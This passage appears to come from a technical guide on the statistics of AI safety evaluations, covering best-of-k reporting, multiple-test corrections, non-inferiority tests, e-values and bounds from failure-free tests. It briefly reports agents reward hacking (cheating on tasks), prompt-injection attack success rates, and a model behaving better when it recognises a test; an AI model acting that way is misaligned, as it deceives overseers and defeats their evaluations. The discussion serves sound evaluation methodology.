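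Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. They tested 18 models and scored each family in two ways. Family pass@4 measures whether the model can succeed at least once, and family pass^4 whether it succeeds consistently across repeated tries and variants.

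The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and their family pass@4 was 100%. Their family pass^4 averaged only 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. They could answer correctly in every family but did not do so reliably in about one family in seven. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

A family score can fall because the model answers the same question differently each time, or because it always gets one of the variants wrong. Users may be able to fix the first problem by asking the question several times and taking the most common answer, but in the second case this will only repeat the error.

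The way Kelly and colleagues chose their questions also affects what the 85.8% means. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so they selected each question by its worst result in 20 tries. A question that each model answers correctly 95% of the time would have a 64% chance of being kept. The exam therefore consists of easy questions that models are known to sometimes get wrong, and the failure rate on ordinary easy questions is probably lower. This doesn't affect the gap between 97% and 86%, because both figures come from the same exam.

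### When the best of k is the honest figure

In a test of dangerous capability, the highest score is the most worrying result, so reporting the best of k runs does not hide bad results, which is the usual objection to the practice. A single run can understate what a model can do if the agent takes a wrong turn early on or the prompt suits it poorly. Someone who wants to misuse the model can easily try again, so a developer who reports only the average of a few runs understates what a persistent person could do with it.

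This argument is most convincing when the user can recognise a success. A hacker can run a program and see whether it breaks into the target. Someone with 100 different recipes for a dangerous substance may need weeks in a laboratory to find the one that works, and the failed attempts could kill them. In pass@k, the test's grader identifies the success, so the figure overstates how much retries help someone who can't check the answers. Milletarì and Kundu add that retries can be undesirable on long tasks, because each one uses substantial time and computing power.

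Luck can also inflate the best result. A model that guesses at random on a multiple-choice test with four options has a 94% chance of at least one right answer in ten tries. With enough tries, almost every model succeeds at least once, so the best result can't be used to tell which model is more dangerous. Among 12 models that Kelly and colleagues chose as representative, family pass@4 lay between 98.5% and 100%, while family pass^4 ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

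A best-of-k figure is honest on three conditions.

- The developer discloses k. Devstral-2 solves 63.5% of tasks at k = 1 and 76.2% at k = 5, so without k a reader can't interpret either number.
- The developer fixes the rule for selection beforehand, including the number of tries, the prompts and tools allowed, and who or what picks the winner. Otherwise a developer who hopes for a low score can stop after a few failures, and one who hopes for a high score can continue until something works.
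- The developer uses the same k for every model in a comparison. If it reported its new model at k = 1 and the old one at k = 5, the new model could look less capable even if it had improved.

When the best result is zero, testers should check that the task can be solved. Anthropic advises that when a leading model never succeeds in 100 tries, the task is usually broken and the model is not incapable. Testers can check this with a reference solution, a known answer that passes the grader. The check matters more for safety than for ordinary product testing, because a product team has good reason to investigate a task on which its agent always fails, while a team that wants to show its model is harmless has less reason to question a zero.

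### What developers and testers publish

Current system cards mix these conventions. According to the summary site jc-aiwiki, the general ability scores in Anthropic's June 2026 card were averages over five tries at the maximum effort setting, so they show the typical result of the strongest configuration. For harmful requests, Anthropic reports the average rate of harmless responses, including in its card for Claude Opus 5.5. This is also a typical result, but supporting a claim about determined misuse requires the worst one.

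Repeated tries are most common in tests of prompt injection, but developers report them differently. VentureBeat compared four companies' documents in June 2026. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave the attackers' success rate after 1, 10 and 100 tries on one test, and after 1 and 200 tries in coding and computer use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, and Google had published no such test for its Gemini 3 models. Meta had a test of 97 agent tasks but gave no results for repeated tries.

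The value of k also changes from one release to the next. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attackers' success rate after 15 tries on a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. That comparison is fair because both models faced the same number of tries. But comparing the 2.0% with the 63% for Opus 4.5 would be a mistake, because the 63% came from 100 tries.

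Gray Swan says its tracker includes every test result. For chemical and biological misuse, the main figure is the chance of a break in one attempt. In November 2026 this was 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are useful for comparing models fairly, but of little use for judging the risk from a persistent attacker. A rate of 2.9% per try is compatible with anything from a 2.9% to a 95% chance of at least one break over 100 independent tries.

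For reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete its task, the tracker gives the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra's average is 0.8%. That average could mean that the agent cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others. After 100 runs of each scenario, it would have cheated at least once in about 55% of the scenarios in the first case and in 4% in the second. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times, so Gray Swan could calculate how often an agent stays honest all five times without any new runs.

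## Which corrections for multiple tests does a safety claim need?

System cards usually report many tests. Suppose a developer compares a new model with the previous one in 12 hazard categories. The two models are equally safe, but each comparison independently has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a rise in harmful answers. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%.

Corrections for multiple tests require stronger evidence from each test to guard against false positives, which are statistically significant results where there is no real effect. A false positive is a false alarm when a developer is checking whether a model has become more dangerous, but it makes the model look safer than it is when the developer is trying to show that a failure rate is below a limit. Because the consequences differ, a correction that makes sense in one case can do harm in the other.

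### Two error rates

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests, called a family. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed a more lenient measure, the false discovery rate. This is the expected share of false positives among the significant results, counted as zero when no result is significant. If no real effects exist, every significant result is false and the two rates are equal. Otherwise the false discovery rate is usually lower, because true positives reduce the share of significant results that are false.

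The family-wise rate grows more slowly when the tests overlap. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and compared all six pairs. At least one false positive occurred 19.2% of the time, compared with 26.5% for six independent tests, because each model appears in three of the pairs. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, reduced the rate to 4.2%. With six real models on 1,497 exam questions, 5 of the 15 differences were significant before correction and 3 afterwards.

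### Three procedures on one list of p-values

Benjamini and Hochberg worked through a medical trial in which 421 heart-attack patients received one of two clot-dissolving treatments. One family of tests compared the treatments on 15 outcomes, and nine of the p-values were below 0.05. The table gives the five smallest p-values and the limit each procedure sets for them.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
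| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0033 | 0.0038 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0033 | 0.0042 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0033 | 0.0045 | 0.0167 |

Bonferroni's procedure divides 5% by the number of tests. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so 15 tests with a 0.33% risk each have a family-wise error rate of at most 5%, however the tests are related. Three results survive. (*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a close relative, Šidák's correction, for sets of confidence intervals from fewer than 100 items. For 12 independent tests it allows 0.43% per test instead of 0.42%.)

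Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, and keeps results until a p-value is over its limit. The chance of keeping any result whose effect doesn't exist is at most 5%. Suppose, for example, that 10 of the 15 effects don't exist. When the procedure reaches the first of those 10, it has kept at most the five real effects, so the limit is at most 0.05/10. The chance that any of the 10 p-values falls below that is at most 5%. Holm's procedure never keeps fewer results than Bonferroni's. Here both keep the same three, but if the third p-value had been 0.0035, only Holm's would have kept it.

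Holm's procedure gains more over Bonferroni's when many of the differences are obvious. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) applied Holm's procedure to all 36 pairs among nine models' scores on MMLU. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.065. The other 33 differences were clear, so the procedure multiplied the smallest remaining p-value by only 3, whereas Bonferroni's would have multiplied it by 36.

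The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps every result on the list down to the last one whose p-value is no larger than its rank times 0.05/15. In the trial, this is the fourth result, for deaths in hospital. A cutoff of 0.0095 would let through at most 15 × 0.0095 = 0.14 false positives on average. Four results pass it, so the estimated share of false ones is 3.6%. A cutoff of 0.0201 would raise this to 6%. The original proof requires independent tests.

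A team that is choosing categories to investigate further can use the false discovery rate, because a few false leads would only waste some of its time. The family-wise error rate is the better choice when one false positive would make the whole conclusion wrong.

### Passing once and passing everywhere

If a model counts as safe when any one of its runs passes, the chance of false assurance grows with every run, and the developer needs the correction for k runs described earlier. If the model must pass in every hazard category, adding categories does not increase that chance, so no such correction is needed. Roger Berger set out this idea in a report, *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980), and his 1982 paper is the standard reference.

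Berger's example is upholstery fabric, which has to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. The buyer tests each property at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. Suppose the fabric burns too easily. The buyer can accept it only if it passes the fire test by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time, and the other eight tests can only lower that chance. The risk of accepting substandard fabric is therefore at most 5% without any correction. This is called an intersection-union test. The risk is highest when one property just misses its standard and all the others are excellent, and under mild conditions it then reaches 5%.

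Requiring a pass in every category can fail good models. Suppose a developer must show that its model's failure rate is below 8% in each of 12 categories, with 200 requests per category. At the 5% significance level, the model passes a category if it gives at most 9 harmful answers. A model with a true failure rate of 4% in every category, half the limit, will pass any one category 72% of the time but all 12 only 2% of the time. Increasing the number of requests to 500 per category would raise its chance of passing all 12 to about 79%.

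A developer frustrated by these odds may want to retest only the categories that failed, but this again gives a category several chances to pass by luck. A category with a true rate of 8% has a 3.7% chance of passing a single test and a 17% chance of passing at least one of five tests with fresh requests.

### How a correction can hide danger

When a test compares a new model with the old one, a significant result is an alarm. Bonferroni's correction for 12 categories lowers the significance level of each test from 5% to 0.42%, which reduces the chance of any false alarm from 46% to about 5%. But suppose the failure rate in one category has doubled from 4% to 8%, and each model has answered 200 requests in it. A one-sided test detects this increase about 52% of the time at the 5% level, but about 17% of the time at the corrected level.

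The developer would need about 850 requests per model in each category to raise the chance of detection to 80% at the corrected level. Without more requests, the corrected tests could easily miss a doubling of harmful answers. Adding categories would lower the chance of detection further, to about 5.5% if the developer added 88 in which nothing had changed.

Whoever decides which tests belong to a family can therefore influence the result. A developer would define the family broadly to get fewer alarms, or narrowly to claim an improvement. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) discloses that its family of eight comparisons was fixed only after the results were available. After correction, one of the eight was no longer significant (adjusted p = 0.077). A better rule is to group tests by the claim they support, as *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought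 in Large Language Models* (2026) does. Chandrahas adds that the correction must cover comparisons that researchers made but didn't report. Outsiders can check that only if they have a complete record.

### Showing that a model is no worse

Finding no significant difference between a new model and the old one does not show that the new one is as safe, which is what developers often want to claim. Suppose the old model gives 8 harmful answers to 200 requests and the new one gives 10. The difference of 1 percentage point is not significant (p = 0.31), but the data are also compatible with a rise of up to 4.4 points, which would more than double the failure rate. A smaller test would have been even less likely to find a significant difference, so treating that result as evidence of safety gives developers a reason to run weaker tests. Correcting for multiple tests makes this problem worse because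 fewer differences then count as significant.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developer first sets a margin, the largest rise it would accept, and then tries to rule out a rise that large or larger. It succeeds if the upper end of the 90% confidence interval for the difference is below the margin. This leaves a 5% risk of error, because only the upper end matters. With a margin of 2 points, the new model in the example fails the test. If the observed rates stayed the same, it would need about 2,300 requests per model to pass. An equivalence test also has to rule out a fall of the same size, so both ends of the interval must lie within the margin.

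The developer must choose the margin in advance. Otherwise, it could see the upper limit of 4.4 points and then decide that 5 was acceptable. It should also compare each release with a fixed reference model, because if each release may be 2 points worse than the one before, five releases can make the model 10 points worse. A claim that the model is no worse in any of 12 categories is a claim about all of them, so Berger's argument applies and the developer can test each category at the 5% level.

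Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited claims of this type about compressed models. Developers compress a model by storing its numbers with less precision, so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and often announce that its quality is practically unchanged. Singh collected 17 such claims from research papers, model cards and software documentation under a preregistered protocol, and 16 met the criteria. None of the 16 came with a margin stated in advance or with the individual answers on the tasks in question, though three came with individual answers on other tasks. Five included too little information for any numerical check.

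For the other 11, Singh applied a margin of 2 percentage points and calculated how many items the test needed:

$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\, p_d}{m^2}$$

Here $m$ is the margin and $p_d$ is the share of items that one version gets right and the other wrong. Ten of the 11 tests had enough items even under pessimistic assumptions about $p_d$. The eleventh had 1,838 and needed 2,010, but it would have had enough if $p_d$ were slightly lower. So most of these tests were probably large enough, but the margin and the data were missing. The threshold is somewhat lenient, though. With just the required number of items and no true difference, a one-sided non-inferiority test succeeds 80% of the time, but an equivalence test only 60%. Raising the equivalence test's rate to 80% takes nearly 40% more items.

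Singh also compared compressed and original models in 1,707 sets of published results. Accuracy changed by a median of 2.2 points, while a median of 12% of items changed result. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 cases, but in 128 of these they got different items right. Among community-made models, 69% of comparisons showed neither equivalence within 2 points nor a significant difference, as did 78% among one vendor's more recent models.

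The audit's count of claims with too few items depends heavily on the margin. Singh first counted one such claim. Treating the differences that the sources had reported as their margins gave five and later four, and dropping that reading brought the count back to one. These claims are about accuracy, but a developer that compresses a model and calls it equally safe needs the same evidence about refusals.

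### Stopping when the result pleases

Ordinary p-values and confidence intervals assume that the tester decided on the number of items beforehand. A tester who checks the result as the answers come in, and stops once it is significant, has another chance of a false positive with each check. At the 5% level, a two-sided test with five evenly spaced checks gives a false positive about 14% of the time, and one with ten checks about 19%. With unlimited checks, a false positive is eventually certain.

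E-values avoid this problem. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of reforms in statistics, describes an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a sceptic claims a model fails on at least 4% of requests, and a gambler with $1 bets that the rate is 2%. Each harmless answer multiplies the gambler's money by about 1.02 (0.98/0.96), and each harmful answer halves it (0.02/0.04). If the true rate is 4%, the expected multiplier is 0.96 × (0.98/0.96) + 0.04 × 0.5 = 1, so the game is fair. If the rate is higher, the gambler loses money on average.

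Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, says that in such a game the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every answer and stop at any time, and the risk of a false positive is still at most 5%. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) sets out why one divided by the winnings is an "anytime-valid" p-value. Ten harmful answers in 500 would leave the gambler with about $24, just enough evidence against the sceptic, while fourteen would leave $1.37, which is almost no evidence.

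If the true rate is 2%, the gambler reaches $20 after about 470 answers on average. If it is 3%, the gambler tends to lose money even though the sceptic is wrong, because the bet assumed too low a rate. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns that a valid method of this type can have no power if its boundary is badly chosen. Spreading the money over bets on several rates reduces this risk but makes the winnings grow more slowly.

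A confidence sequence applies the same idea to intervals. It gives one interval for each moment of the test, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. *CELEUS* (2026) builds one for language-model tests by running two bets against every possible score, one that the true score is higher and one that it is lower. The interval consists of the scores that the bets haven't yet ruled out. Such intervals are wider than ordinary ones because they must remain valid whenever the test is stopped.

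The guarantee doesn't cover a tester who throws away a losing game and starts again with a new dollar. Someone who plays 20 games and shows only the best has the same advantage as a developer who reports the best of 20 runs. The average of the winnings from all 20 games is still a valid e-value, however much the games overlap, but you need a record of every game to calculate it.

### One test set, many model versions

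Developers also reuse the same requests for one model version after another. Bonferroni's correction works when the list of candidates is fixed in advance, but here each new version depends on how the earlier ones scored, so the candidates gradually adapt to the test set. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) explains that keeping the requests secret doesn't prevent this, because the scores reveal information about the requests.

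Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the effect with random data. They gave 20,000 examples random labels, so no predictor could have a true accuracy above 50%, and held out half of the examples. An analyst used the held-out half to help choose 500 of 10,000 meaningless variables, then tested the finished predictor on that same half and measured an accuracy of over 63%.

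Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that sits between the analyst and the held-out data. If a predictor does about equally well on the training data and the held-out data, the program returns only the training score. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with random noise added. After a set number of these noisy answers, it stops answering altogether.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for competitions. The leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. This defeats an attack in which someone submits many random guesses, keeps those that score above average and combines them by majority vote. With $k$ submissions and $n$ test items, the attack can inflate the score on an ordinary leaderboard by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$. The Ladder's error is at most on the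 order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, which hardly grows with the number of submissions.

Automated developers make the problem more pressing, because they can try hundreds of changes. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model improve a classification program over 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round and one fixed test set. Under the usual acceptance rules, up to 20.7% of accepted changes were not real improvements. Sun and colleagues instead told the model only which proposal, if any, had won, and corrected for every sequence of decisions that could have occurred. By round 10, after two accepted changes, this correction allows each comparison only about a 2 in a billion chance of a false positive. A change then has to be about 5.9 standard errors better than the current version, compared with 1.6 for a single test. With this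 method, no false improvements were accepted, and the final program was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative.

Ordinary reuse of a test set often does less damage in practice than the theory allows. An analysis of more than 100 Kaggle competitions found little severe overfitting. For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and chose their settings either on a separate validation set or directly on the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated the scores, but in 20 of 24 combinations of model and task the average gain was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. The ranking of models barely changed as long as all of them had the same advantage.

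This is only partly reassuring for safety tests. A release limit depends on the score itself, so a preserved ranking doesn't protect against inflated scores. Developers also go beyond adjusting a few settings when they read the failed answers and train the next version on similar requests. In the extreme case, which Fregonara and colleagues checked, models trained on the test data itself reached 98.9% to 100% accuracy. Patching a model against known failures falls somewhere between adjusting settings and training on the test data, so a developer that does this should test again on fresh requests.

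### Should testers correct at all?

Many researchers object to routine correction. Benjamini and Hochberg argued that family-wise control makes real effects much harder to find and is often unnecessary, because an overall conclusion can still be right despite a few false positives. Correction also seems to penalise thorough testing. A developer that tests one category may use the 5% level, while one that tests 12 must use 0.42% and is less likely to detect a problem in any given category. Some researchers would rather publish every result uncorrected and let readers judge. Another option is partial pooling, which estimates all the categories together and pulls extreme results towards the average.

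These objections are convincing for alarms but much weaker for assurances that a developer has picked from many attempts, because there the correction protects the public from a false claim of safety. Publishing all results uncorrected also works only if the developer leaves none out.

Testers can keep most of an alarm's sensitivity and avoid most false alarms by testing twice. In the example with 12 categories, the developer would test each one at the 5% level without correction, then retest any that raised an alarm with 850 fresh requests per model, again at the 5% level. If nothing had changed, the chance of a confirmed false alarm would be about 3%, and the retests would require about 500 extra requests per model on average. A true doubling from 4% to 8% would be confirmed about half the time, compared with 17% under Bonferroni's correction.

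## What does a test without failures show?

If a model gives no harmful answers to 500 harmful requests, its failure rate on the test is 0%. The usual standard error, √(0 × 1 / 500), is also zero, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 0%. That interval is too narrow, because a model that answers one such request in 1,000 harmfully has a 61% chance of completing the same test without a failure.

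### The rule of three

If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, all $n$ of them are clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

When a test finds no failures in n attempts, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. Finding no harmful answers in 500 attempts is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6%. At any higher rate, more than 95% of such tests would have produced at least one harmful answer.

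A 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, made the rule well known. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how strongly a run without failures favours a safer model over one that fails twice as often. With 520 harmful prompts, the size of the public test AdvBench, a clean run is about 14 times as likely from a model that fails 0.5% of the time as from one that fails 1% of the time. That is good evidence about failures this common. With rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, either model would probably pass, so a clean run is only 1.3 times as likely from the safer one and gives almost no evidence about such rare failures.

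A better attack can add more evidence than a longer list of prompts. Suppose an attack campaign would break a risky model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. Kaur calculates that one failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at the lower pair of rates. But if the campaign would break each model 90% of the time, its failure doesn't help the tester tell which one they have. A high attack success rate on other models therefore isn't enough to make a clean result convincing.

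### Which interval to report

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often the usual 95% confidence interval misses the true accuracy on small tests. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which explains why averages over many items follow a bell curve.) They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0% and 100% and, for each accuracy, simulated 200 tests of each size. With 100 items per test, the intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

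The shortfall is much larger when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 0.2%, 37% of 500-request runs have no failures, so their usual interval has zero width. The usual interval then contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

Several better methods exist. The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called exact, excludes only the failure rates that would make the observed count too improbable. When a test has no failures, its one-sided upper limit is the exact value that the rule of three approximates. The Wilson interval still uses the bell curve but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution over failure rates before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior makes every rate equally likely, $k$ failures in $n$ trials lead to a Beta$(1+k,\,1+n-k)$ distribution.

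| Method, for 0 failures in 500 | One-sided 95% limit | Upper end of a two-sided 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual standard error | 0% | 0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.60% | 0.74% |
| Wilson | 0.54% | 0.76% |
| Bayesian, every rate equally likely beforehand | 0.60% | 0.73% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior (more weight near 0% and 100%) | 0.38% | 0.50% |

Statistical software often prints the two-sided interval, which reserves half of the 5% error for the lower end. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the Clopper-Pearson lower limit is always zero when no harmful answers turn up, so a one-sided limit gives a tighter upper bound from the same run.

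Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals because Clopper-Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. For a safety claim, an interval that is too wide seems a smaller fault than one that is too narrow, and Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate.

The two Bayesian rows differ by more than a third, although statisticians regard both priors as neutral. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns of such conflicts and recommends a prior based on what people know. It also warns that deliberately cautious limits can distort later calculations. If a model passes 500 requests in each of 12 hazard categories, averaging the 12 limits gives 0.6%, but pooling all 6,000 requests, with no failures, gives a limit of 0.05% for the average rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* likewise criticizes the rule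 of three because its pessimism compounds when people combine risks.

### One clean run among twenty

Suppose the model in the invented test has a true failure rate of 0.2%. One run of 500 requests has a 37% chance of showing no failures, and the chance that at least one of 20 runs shows none is above 99.9%. A developer who runs the test 20 times is almost certain to get a clean result to publish, even though the model gives about 20 harmful answers across those runs.

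A reader who knows only that the developer ran the test $k$ times and reports a clean run can still correct the limit. With Bonferroni's correction, the chance that a single run is clean has to fall to 0.05/$k$ instead of 0.05, so the limit becomes

$$\frac{3 + \ln k}{n}$$

The natural logarithm of 20 is also about 3, so 20 runs double the limit, from 0.6% to 1.2%.

### Twenty clean runs

Now suppose that all 20 runs are clean, which makes 10,000 harmless answers. What they show depends on how closely answers to the same request are related. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers to one request, $n$ requests with $K$ answers each are worth about as much as

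$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nK}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. This is the effective sample size. A correlation of 0.1 means that after one harmful answer to a request, the next answer to it has roughly a 10% chance of being harmful too.

| Answers to the same request | Effective sample size | 95% upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| Correlation of 0.1 | about 3,450 | 0.09% |
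| Identical | 500 | 0.6% |

The formula was made for averages and is a little too cautious for runs without failures. If the correlation arises because a few requests fail 10% of the time and the rest never do, a direct calculation gives 0.07%. By either calculation, repetition has helped a great deal.

These limits also assume that the judge catches every harmful answer. If it catches only 80%, they all rise by a quarter.

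### Why clean results cannot reveal the correlation

A tester can estimate a correlation only if the answers vary. If some answers had been harmful, the tester could see whether they came from a few requests or many. But when all 10,000 answers are harmless, all three rows of the table predict the same data. The developer has to get the correlation from another source, such as an earlier checkpoint that failed on some of these requests.

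Engineers who assess safety-critical software face the same difficulty. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, consider a protection system for a nuclear power plant that must fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000. In the extreme case, the test results are perfectly correlated, so the system passes either every test or none. A system slightly worse than the limit then has a probability of almost 0.9999 of passing them all, whether there are ten or ten million. Results could be correlated in this way if the tests are all too easy or if the check on the outputs misses failures. A language model that recognises a test and behaves better during it could produce the same record.

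Their method is conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011. An assessor rarely knows enough to specify a whole prior, so the method asks for only a few beliefs and finds the prior that fits them and supports the claim least. Suppose an assessor is 75% sure, before testing, that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to claim that it fails less than once in 10,000. The worst prior puts the 75% exactly at one in 100,000 and the other 25% at one in 10,000. After $n$ independent clean tests, the assessor's confidence is at least

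$$\frac{0.75\,(1-0.00001)^n}{0.75\,(1-0.00001)^n + 0.25\,(1-0.0001)^n}$$

This exceeds 95% after about 20,500 tests. But suppose the assessor also sees a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated. In the worst case, if they are correlated, the system fails too often but still passes nearly every time.

| Clean tests | Minimum confidence, tests certainly independent | Minimum confidence, 5% chance of correlation |
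| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 36,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |

The confidence shown in the last column peaks at 90% and then falls, even though every test succeeds. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands would probably fail at least once in 300,000 independent tests, so a longer run without failures starts to suggest that something is wrong with the tests.

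*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes an exception. Confidence doesn't collapse if the system may be simple enough to have no faults at all, because having no faults would also explain a record without failures. Salako and Zhao don't extend this to self-driving cars, whose software relies on imperfect machine learning, and it is hard to see why a language model would qualify.

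Research on self-driving cars found that a few isolated failures can eventually justify more confidence than no failures. An isolated failure followed by many successes is evidence that the results are not all bound to be the same.

The worst case is deliberately extreme, and few assessors would assign the whole 5% to perfect correlation. Still, a developer that has recorded no failures should put some of its effort into checking that the test can detect one, for instance by mixing known harmful answers with those the judge grades.

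### From a test to millions of users

If users send 10 million requests of the tested kind a day, even the most favourable limit, a rate of 0.03%, would still allow 3,000 harmful answers a day. The developer would need 30 million independent clean answers to show at the 95% level that the average is below one harmful answer a day.

In a Bayesian calculation that treats every failure rate as equally likely beforehand, the chance that $n$ clean trials will be followed by $m$ more is $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$. After 10,000 clean answers, the next 10,000 have an even chance of all being clean, and the next 10 million have about a 0.1% chance. These figures depend on the prior. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore used conservative Bayesian inference in 2013 to find the lowest chance of future success that fits an assessor's stated beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of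 Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends that work.

Aircraft engineers reached the limits of testing decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses a typical requirement for flight-control software, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for about 10 billion hours on average before its first failure, which would take 1.14 million years with one copy or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

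Developers had hoped to save time by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after one fix to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

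Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that scientific grounds support only relatively modest claims of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is less pessimistic and argues that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

How far this applies to language models depends on how low a failure rate is being claimed. Flight software has to run in real time, but a company can have thousands of copies of a model answer requests at once, so it may be able to afford 30 million answers. It is harder to get millions of distinct requests that resemble what users will send, and to grade the answers. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would produce 30,000 false alarms. For failures that must not happen even once in billions of requests,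 passing tests can't be the main evidence.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

Two models with equally clean records may differ in how close they came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict failures that a test is too small to contain. For each request, they estimate the probability $p$ that an answer will show the harmful behaviour. They convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and take the ten requests with the highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that the share of requests scoring above $\psi$, written $S(\psi)$, often follows a straight line at the top end:

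$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit the line to the ten scores and extend it to rarer requests. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a 0.01% chance of getting a harmful answer and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. The base-10 logarithms of these chances are −4 and −2, so the logarithm halves with each tenfold increase in requests. The next values are −1 and −0.5, which means a 10% chance for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 32% for the riskiest in 100,000. A test of 1,000 requests with one answer each would probably have produced no harmful answers.

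In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was a factor of about 50 because some misses were very large.

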